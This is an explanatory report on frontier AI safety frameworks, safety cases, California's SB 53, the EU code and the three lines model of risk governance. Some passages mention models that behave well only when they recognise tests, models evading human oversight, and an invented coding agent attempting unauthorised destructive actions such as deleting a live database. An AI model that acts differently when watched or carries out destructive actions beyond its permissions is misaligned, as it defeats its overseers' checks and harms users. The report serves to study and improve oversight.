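The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July has four capability thresholds. The first two are the ability to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to commit sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research and development (R&D), above all research on AI itself.

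For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. The two lists can differ a good deal. When a model can help develop new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to share what it learns about the threats with policymakers. It recommends that the industry make a strong case that even well-funded groups couldn't reliably get past the safeguards or steal the model. Making that case would probably require security at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation.

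OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two tiers. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

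Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" for misuse, for AI research and, more tentatively, for models that might undermine human control. Its tests have alert thresholds low enough to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. An alert leads to a response plan that one or more of Google's internal councils must approve, according to a passage from the framework quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong.

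| Company | What triggers a requirement | What it demands | If the requirement is unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model crosses one of four thresholds | The company's planned safeguards, plus a public Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Anthropic may proceed if it judges that benefits justify the risk. It promises to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability in one of three areas | High: safeguards before release. Critical: also during development | No release at High. At Critical, no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI may adjust requirements if a rival acts first |
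| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold, then a critical capability level | A response plan and an argument that the safeguards are adequate | No general release until an internal body accepts the argument |

OpenAI's rule in the last column, which looks the strictest, has an exception. As *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported when the framework came out, OpenAI may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the risk has really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in an early 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

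The word "adequate" also leaves room for judgement. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't state how sure OpenAI must be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a fair criticism of the text, because the strictness of a rule against release without adequate safeguards depends on what evidence the company demands.

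OpenAI had to apply its upper tier in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and on expert assessments. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious trigger because it makes the company act on doubt. If a company waits for proof that a model can break into well-defended systems, that proof may come from an actual break-in. But doubt becomes normal as models improve, and a company that can never rule out a tier will be under pressure to redefine it.

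### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, the company had promised from the start to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. That promise didn't depend on what competitors did. Such promises were once the norm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an early edition that compared three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

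On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a complete rewrite. Its main reason was a collective action problem.

The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing exact safeguards for future models was too rigid, because nobody knew what those models would need.

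Whether a pause would make the world less safe depends on how much riskier the other developers would become. If five developers each caused an equal share of the total risk, and one paused while the others carried on as before, the total would fall by a fifth. For the pause to increase the total risk while it lasted, the other four would each have to become more than 25% riskier, perhaps because they gained customers and money and hurried their next models. That could happen, particularly over several years, but it isn't obvious that it would, and a pause of a few weeks would hardly cause it. The loss of safety research is harder to quantify and is probably the stronger part of Anthropic's argument.

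Critics reply that every developer can make the same argument. If each will pause only when the others do, none is bound to pause, and the promise disappears just as models become dangerous enough for it to matter. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* on a public statement against Anthropic that their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led in November. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award in computing. The organisers cite the February change among the company's failings.

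Anthropic has kept only two conditional promises to delay, and both apply only to models past the automated R&D threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards and its own are weaker. In the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, Anthropic no longer promises to delay, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

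In return, the new policy requires more disclosure. Anthropic must report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, even if its competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the argument that others would cause the harm anyway, it must explain how its risks compare with theirs and get approval from above the chief executive. Readers get more information about the risk than they did under the old policy, but fewer commitments they can check.

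### A decision about biological weapons

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5 against two weapons thresholds before releasing it in September 2026. Its system cards call these thresholds CB-1 (help with known weapons) and CB-2 (replacing the experts needed for new ones). Three weeks before that release, Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2.

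Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 mainly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models' results differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the expanded biological safeguards it already used on its Fable models. These safeguards seem close to the wider protections that the policy plans for CB-2, so a CB-2 classification might have changed the product less than the tier names suggest.

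Anthropic's next decision concerned Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes test results from the model's system card. Participants had up to 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5.

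However, no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still made subtle but frequent errors of judgement, such as citing research that was only superficially relevant or overestimating how new a small variation was. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2. This is a reasonable way to weigh the results, because CB-2 is about replacing an expert's judgement, and a model can save a competent team two weeks of reading without knowing which design will work.

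Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the verdict but asks what score would have changed it. Nothing he quotes shows how far above 3 out of 10 the feasibility score would have had to be. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be tested against thresholds set in advance, but Anthropic abandoned fixed tests in October 2024, saying that they may miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold requires, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Instead, its staff must argue that the model is far enough from the threshold. A series of small improvements can escape this method because each looks too minor to matter. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in advance.

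The decision also covered who gets which version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer. Mythos lets researchers do legitimate work that Fable's safeguards would block, but preventing misuse then depends more on vetting applicants and less on filters.

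Safeguards keep changing after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85% in August because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. It kept blocking requests in fields with obvious dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. The change would not have reduced safety if all the newly allowed requests were harmless, but a count of blocked requests can't show whether they were. A company that loosens a filter therefore has to test it again with attacks.

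Monitoring can also catch misuse that filters miss. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. The case is evidence that monitoring works at least some of the time, but also that the safeguards had not prevented this use.

### When the threshold is a rate of progress

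Anthropic's threshold for automated research was even harder to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and is likely to speed up further as a result. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed is equivalent to a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase. Reaching that speed takes much more than doubling each researcher's output, since twice the work doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

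In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its former speed without AI, and AI prevents that fall, AI has doubled the rate without crossing the threshold. Anthropic argues that the two trends could keep cancelling out, in which case nothing dramatic would follow. But the slowdown might end, for instance when new data centres open, and the company would then find that it had been past the danger point for some time.

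METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, after METR had seen a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, which leaves it unclear whether the speedup had passed a limit of 2.

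Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, puts the model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a stock market filing from the next day, in which the company told investors that it had met the threshold. The company based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. But somebody who read only the system card would have missed the more important finding.

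Meeting the threshold requires several safeguards, and Anthropic publicly tracks some of them against target dates. One goal was to develop an internal method that could find ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic had compared an automated attacker's results with the outsiders' findings from April to September, and it judged the comparison itself. Other planned safeguards include logs of all critical AI development work and unusually ambitious security research.

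On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), researchers were to use the time to develop new protections, and the delay could be extended if the company wasn't satisfied by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive still describes halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he wants the industry to slow down, and proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

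Anthropic's delay weakens the claim that a company in a race can't wait at all. The delay was also voluntary, since the company's policy didn't require it. It applies to general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Holding back a release doesn't by itself stop staff from using the model to speed up research, which is the risk behind the threshold Anthropic had just met.

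### How a safety case carries the evidence

Whoever approves a release can't read every test result, so they need to know how the results support the conclusion and where that support is weak. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that Mythos is safe for vetted laboratories doesn't show that it would be safe for the public.

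*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In a safety case, they have to state a claim, such as "criminals will not get decisive help from this model more than once in 100 attempts", then give the reasons for believing it and the evidence for each reason. Whoever decides whether to go ahead can then question the weakest part of the argument. A test report might show only that filters stopped 300 simulated attacks, leaving the reader to work out whether that is enough.

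Anthropic structures part of its August 2026 Risk Report in a similar way, basing its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The third is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Other claims cover how far safeguards would limit the damage if the earlier claims were wrong, and whether the analysts have considered enough threats.

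The third claim rests on four weaker ones, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the particular training used for these models, and tests of the finished models. Two of the four support only the conclusion that the problem is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all mislead in the same way.

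Invented numbers show how much depends on this. A manager initially thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden problem, which is odds of 1 to 4. Three lines of evidence all look good, and each is three times as likely to look good if there is no problem. If they are independent, the odds become

1 : (4 × 3 × 3 × 3) = 1 : 108

and the chance of a problem is about 0.9%. But a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could produce all three good results. If the second and third lines then add nothing to the first, the odds are only 1 to 12 and the chance is almost 8%. A well-built safety case makes this visible, because it shows that three branches of the argument rest on the same assumption.

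A written safety argument can still be wrong, and people who want to launch a product are good at finding reasons to launch it, so safety engineers give the argument to someone whose job is to find flaws in it. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers, and METR's disagreement about the research threshold shows what they can add. METR agreed that the risk was low but rejected one step in the argument, which it could not have done if it had seen only the conclusion.

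OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies safety cases to training, an earlier stage than release. A case for training can't rely on tests of the model, because the model doesn't exist yet when the decision is due. The evidence has to come from forecasts, smaller models and the safeguards around the training run, such as isolation from the internet and points at which staff stop and test. The argument also has to be renewed as training goes on. For example, a case based on the model's lack of hacking skill expires at the trigger point where the model acquires that skill.

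### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. These are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model will help make a weapon or evade its developer's control, and so contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

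Each company must publish a framework that covers ten topics. It must describe how it uses recognised standards, how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models against theft, responds to safety incidents, governs this work internally, and decides when to update the framework. Finally, it must address the risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

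The law requires companies to follow the framework they publish, but it doesn't tell them where to set a threshold or when to pause. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

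*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by a group led by Scott Singer, explains the logic of California's approach. Because legislating too early may entrench bad rules but waiting leaves people exposed, the state trusts companies to design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. In November 2026, several basic choices about how to apply California's law were still open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The group also wants California to build up its capacity for independent evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates its own research.

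Fining companies that break their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less in those frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal documents separate from their main policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's code, mostly for models it has released and in some cases for models it uses internally. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary. A company that keeps its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document may be able to break them without breaking the law, unless a court decides that the document is part of its legally required framework.

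## How responsibility is divided inside a company

A company that prohibits releasing a model without adequate safeguards still has to settle who decides whether they are adequate. If the head of product decides alone, the person with the most to gain from the launch also judges whether it is safe. If five people decide together, each can later blame the other four. Banks faced both problems long before AI companies did, and many now use the three lines model, which divides risk work among the people who own a risk, the people who support and challenge them, and internal audit.

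### The three lines model

The origins of the three lines of defense model are obscure. Banking regulators described something similar in 1999 and began to recommend the model after failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) cites a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, in which 88% of all respondents and 96% of those at financial institutions said they had adopted the model. Schuett found no sign in public documents that large technology companies or AI research labs had adopted it, and explained how they could.

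The first line consists of the teams that do research and build products. They own the risks of what they make because they are closest to those risks. Within these teams, responsibility runs from the manager of a single project or product up to the executive in charge of technology or science. If the AI is only part of a product, as the speech generator WaveNet was in Google Assistant, the lead for that part owns its risks. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility between two executives because that dilutes it.

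The second line is a separate risk function, usually a risk management team and the legal and compliance team. It supplies expertise that product teams lack, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and it writes procedures and trains staff. It also asks whether the product teams' safeguards work and whether they have missed anything. In Schuett's version, the risk function advises but doesn't make decisions. But lawyers who are themselves responsible for making a product comply with the law belong to the first line.

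Most large technology companies already have a risk management team, but according to Schuett these teams mostly deal with risks to the company, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. He would extend their work to cover harm to outsiders. A separate AI team could again make it unclear who is responsible.

The third line, internal audit, is a permanent department that is independent of management and checks the work of both the product teams and the risk function. Auditors might interview research leads, sit in on development meetings, or hire a red team to find out whether their colleagues overlooked a risk. They report to the audit committee of the board, most of whose members don't work at the company. These directors serve part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, so they need someone inside the company who can inform them and doesn't answer to those executives. The board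 can act on what it learns, if necessary by replacing the chief executive.

Outside auditors can't fully replace internal ones. They may lack context, companies hesitate to show them confidential research, and an outside audit usually covers only one point in time. In 2023 most medium-sized AI labs had no internal audit department, so Schuett thought they needed to set one up. He thought large technology companies, most of which already had one, needed to extend its work to AI.

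### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies much the same division to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Commitment 8, a company that signs the code has to assign four responsibilities for severe risks:

- **Oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks and the response to serious incidents.
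- **Support and monitoring:** helping the owners and keeping watch on their work.
- **Assurance:** informing the board, or another suitable independent body, whether that work is adequate.

The company divides responsibility among five levels: the board in its supervisory role, the top executives, the operational teams and, if it has them, internal and external auditors. It may choose an arrangement that suits its structure, but the code describes one that counts as compliance without further justification if it is appropriate to the risks.

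In that arrangement, a specific committee of the board oversees the work. The executives who run research or products own the risks and assign parts of them to the managers below. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance, with help from an audit department and, where appropriate, from outsiders. This is the three lines model without the name, and its description includes the phrase "cascading responsibility structure", which Schuett also uses.

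The executive who monitors the risks must not also be responsible for research, products or any other core business that could create them. Otherwise, a head of research might have to judge her own department's safety work while trying to finish a model. But this rule is only a condition of the ready-made arrangement, so a company that breaks it can still try to show that it has divided responsibility suitably. The rule also doesn't stop the monitoring executive from reporting to a chief executive who badly wants to launch the model.

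In small and medium-sized companies, one director can take on the committee's work, and the board can review the safety work periodically in place of an audit department.

Commitment 8 also requires the board and top executives to ensure that everyone responsible for risk has enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk team can't run the thousands of test tasks that the coding agent's limit requires if training runs take up every available chip.

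The last part of the commitment concerns risk culture, which is much harder to check. The code lists possible signs of a healthy culture but does not require them: leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, anonymous surveys show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, managers act on what staff report, and nobody is punished for giving the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true. Surveys are weak evidence where they matter most, because employees who fear retaliation may not believe that a survey is anonymous.

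The experts who led the drafting also thought existing law gave whistleblowers too little protection. In a statement published with the code, they recommended that the EU's AI Office set up its own channel for disclosures about AI, with the option to report anonymously.

A company that doesn't follow the code has to show another way that it meets its obligations under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce these obligations from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or recalling a model.

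### The four layers of the Joint Commitment

American companies have made a similar promise that is not backed by law. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, and the others sent their chief executives. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

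It describes four layers of safeguards and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The first is "robust internal controls" on what models can do and how they behave, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. These controls must also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that each company empowers to ensure that the safeguards and monitoring work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from everyone involved.

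| Three lines model | EU code, Commitment 8 | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Research and product teams (first line) | Ownership | Layer 1: internal safeguards |
| Risk function (second line) | Support and monitoring | Layer 2: internal team, on one reading |
| Internal audit (third line) | Assurance | Layer 2: internal team, on another reading |
| Outside auditors | Assurance, where appropriate | Layer 3: independent auditor or evaluator |
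| Board | Oversight | Layer 4: independent board committee |

The internal team in layer 2 could be a risk function or an audit team. Fixing problems doesn't suit an audit team, because it is management's job and auditors who had ordered a repair would later have to judge their own decision. But layer 4 mentions reports from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is an audit team. If so, the commitment doesn't provide for a risk function that challenges the product team before a launch, and if the team is the risk function, there is no provision for internal audit. Layer 2 also doesn't require the team to be independent, so a company could put it under the head of product.

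The outside auditor also has a narrow task, which is to assess whether the safeguards "are operating as intended", according to the text in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a company intends its monitor to catch half of all destructive commands and the monitor catches 52%, the auditor can truthfully give the company a clean report. Under the EU code, assurance covers whether the safeguards are adequate, so an auditor could also object that half is far too few.

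The four layers don't include a risk tolerance or a named risk owner. They also don't specify who chooses the auditor, how much the auditor can see, how often audits happen, or whether anyone outside the company can read the results.

There is also no enforcement. Trump, who opposes federal legislation, called the commitment "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a stopgap in the absence of such legislation. When asked about misuse, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with it. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers.

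California might still be able to enforce parts of the commitment. If a company includes the four layers in the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, the state can seek penalties when the company ignores them. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer to leave the layers out of the framework.

Opinions of the commitment depend largely on what people compare it with. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, believes only legal liability, regulation and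 an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm.

The commitment is weaker than a law, but it adds to what at least one of the companies had already promised, since Meta had declined to sign the EU code in July 2025. If a company has no audit team, its directors and employees can also cite the commitment as a public text signed by their chief executive.

### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

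The three companies give the final decision to different people. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff | Staff who prepare the response plan and the safety argument |
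| Approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy). In some cases also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Can veto | Board and trust, in the cases that need their approval | Board, which can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The council whose approval is needed |
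| Audits | Outside reviewers of some Risk Reports | Outside evaluators and experts, when OpenAI asks them | Parent company's internal audit department. Outside groups test some models |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no equivalent at the other two companies. Anthropic gave the trust the power to elect a majority of its board. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees are independent of management and investors and own no shares in the company. The same announcement named Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as the newest trustee. In April 2026 Anthropic changed its policy so that the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, approves the choice of reviewers, and gets regular briefings.

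According to GovAI, the trust and the board must both approve the Risk Report when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the harm that competitors would cause anyway. Approval from outside management makes sense here because an executive in a race will find that argument easy to believe. An independent third party must also review the report if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic considers the published version significantly redacted.

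The trust's right to request a review probably matters more than the briefings. Trustees who only hear from management are in the same position as Schuett's part-time directors. Reviewers of their own give them something like the independent source of information that internal audit gives a board. In a section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's own model, Claude, also reviews the risk assessment. Anthropic may find errors this way, but a model can't provide independent assurance about whether it is trustworthy.

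At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive, who decides what to do, including whether to accept any residual risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, so the real check is the board and its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that this committee could require safeguards or halt a release. Few other bodies inside an AI company have such explicit power, but the committee may hear of a dispute only after everyone below it has committed to a launch date.

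At Google DeepMind, councils of senior staff approve model releases, so no executive can release a model alone. But the councils are part of management, so they can't serve as the third line, which is internal audit. Schuett argues that an ethics board can do audit work only if it is independent of management.

Some of these arrangements would fit poorly with the EU code's rule on separating monitoring from research. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved decisions on training and release. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, held the post from October 2024. Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, led its AGI Safety Council in 2025. A company can still follow the arrangement the code provides by treating such people as risk owners and giving the monitoring to another executive.

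But because Kaplan and Legg are researchers, they can tell when a test result looks wrong, which a risk officer who has just arrived from a bank probably can't. A company could get both expertise and independence by moving an experienced researcher into the risk function and taking away their research duties.

### Every role for one risk

The company with the coding agent tolerates at most 50 unauthorised destructive actions a year. The table shows how it divides responsibility for that risk, from the engineers to the board. Like the agent, all the details are invented.

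| Role | Position in the model | Task | May decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers on the permission system and the monitor | First line | Keep their own safeguard within its share of the limit, and report odd cases | To withdraw their own changes |
| Head of model training | First line | Keeps the model's attempts within its share | To restore an earlier version |
| Product lead (risk owner) | First line | Keeps the total within the limit, including failures that several safeguards share | To switch off a command or the whole agent |
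| Head of product | First line | Answers for the risk among the executives and pays for safeguards | To move staff or postpone a release |
| Chief risk officer and team | Second line | Question the forecasts, test the safeguards together, and keep the risk register | To hold a release for 10 working days |
| Lawyers | Second line | Advise on customer contracts and incident reports | Nothing |
| Chief executive | Management | Settles disputes in writing | To lift a hold, if the risk is within the limit |
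| Head of internal audit | Third line | Follows a sample of requirements down to their evidence, and checks how people used holds and overrides | What to audit |
| Outside evaluator | External assurance | Attacks the finished agent and reports to internal audit and the board committee | Which attacks to try |
| Risk committee of the board | Board | Sets the limit and hears from the risk officer, the auditors and the evaluator | To change the limit or stop a release |

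One Monday the monitor's engineers replace it with a cheaper model, and a new version of the agent is due out on Friday. The permission system and the new monitor both pass their separate tests. The risk team then replays 2,000 attempted destructive actions through both safeguards together. At the limit, about 2 should get through, since the safeguards may together fail in 1 in 1,000 attempts, but 9 do. The company expects 50,000 attempts a year, so at this rate it would have

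50,000 × 9/2,000 = 225

destructive actions a year. Even allowing for luck in a test of this size, the result is far too high. In 7 of the 9 cases, the inventory wrongly listed a live database as a test copy. Neither team of engineers is responsible for the inventory, so without a risk owner for the total, each could correctly report that its own safeguard works.

The chief risk officer puts the release on hold and takes the result to the product lead, who proposes releasing the agent on Friday with database deletion switched off instead of waiting for the company to correct the inventory. The risk team repeats the test on that version, finds that nothing gets through, and lifts the hold.

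If the head of product had insisted on releasing the original version, the chief executive could not have approved it, because only the board's committee can change the limit. Some weeks later, internal audit examines why engineers could replace a safeguard without automatically triggering a new test of both together.

The product lead has the most important authority and responsibility in the table. She can switch off the agent without asking anyone, and she answers for the total. She needs both, because without the authority she would be a scapegoat, and without the responsibility she could disrupt customers' work without having to explain it.

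METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example for companies that want to set out roles for managing their own risks. It is written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical frontier developer and draws mainly on the EU code. Its section on risk responsibility has the same three parts as the code's Commitment 8.

### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

Critics say the three lines model creates a false sense of security. Schuett quotes a study of banks by Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

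A calculation with invented numbers shows when extra checks make things worse. A careful reviewer who works alone finds 80% of serious faults and misses 20%. Three equally careful reviewers whose mistakes are independent would together miss only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

But if each relaxes because two others are also checking, and finds only 40%, together they miss

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%

The company now pays three reviewers and misses slightly more faults than it did with one. It misses even more if the reviewers depend on the same information. Schuett also reports the criticism that the risk team may not realise it sees only what the product team chooses to show it. If the product team's report leaves out the inventory, the risk team and the auditors may approve the same incomplete account.

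Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but doesn't think they justify rejecting the model. Gaps also appear without it, for instance when two teams each wrongly believe that the other is dealing with a risk, and assigning roles systematically can reveal them. For catastrophic risks, he would rather have too much overlap than a gap. He concedes that much depends on whether the people involved are able and willing to look for problems, and that his case is theoretical, since he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk.

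The EU code deals with the problem mainly by assigning each responsibility to particular people. This helps only if their tasks differ. In the coding agent's table, the engineers test their own safeguard, the risk team tests the safeguards together, and the auditors check whether the tests took place and whether anyone ignored the results. The auditors can't assume that the risk team has already done the auditing, because its job is different. But fewer people then check each thing, so the company loses some of the protection of overlapping checks.

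### Whether a risk officer can stop a launch

It is harder to answer the objection that a risk function has little power near a launch date. Schuett cites work by Arndorfer and Minto on financial institutions, where the people taking risks had incentives to put profit first. Risk staff often worked too closely with them and picked up their attitude to risk, and many lacked the expertise to challenge the risk-takers. At an AI company, the launch date also limits the time for tests, so a risk team that receives a model two days before launch can't finish two weeks of tests, whatever its formal powers.

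Schuett proposes giving the risk function and the auditors access to people above the product teams. The chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, while internal audit reports to the audit committee. The board can replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety. In other industries, people complain that internal audit steps in too late or sides with management. Schuett attributes these problems to how companies organize and staff the department, and thinks AI companies should take precautions against them.

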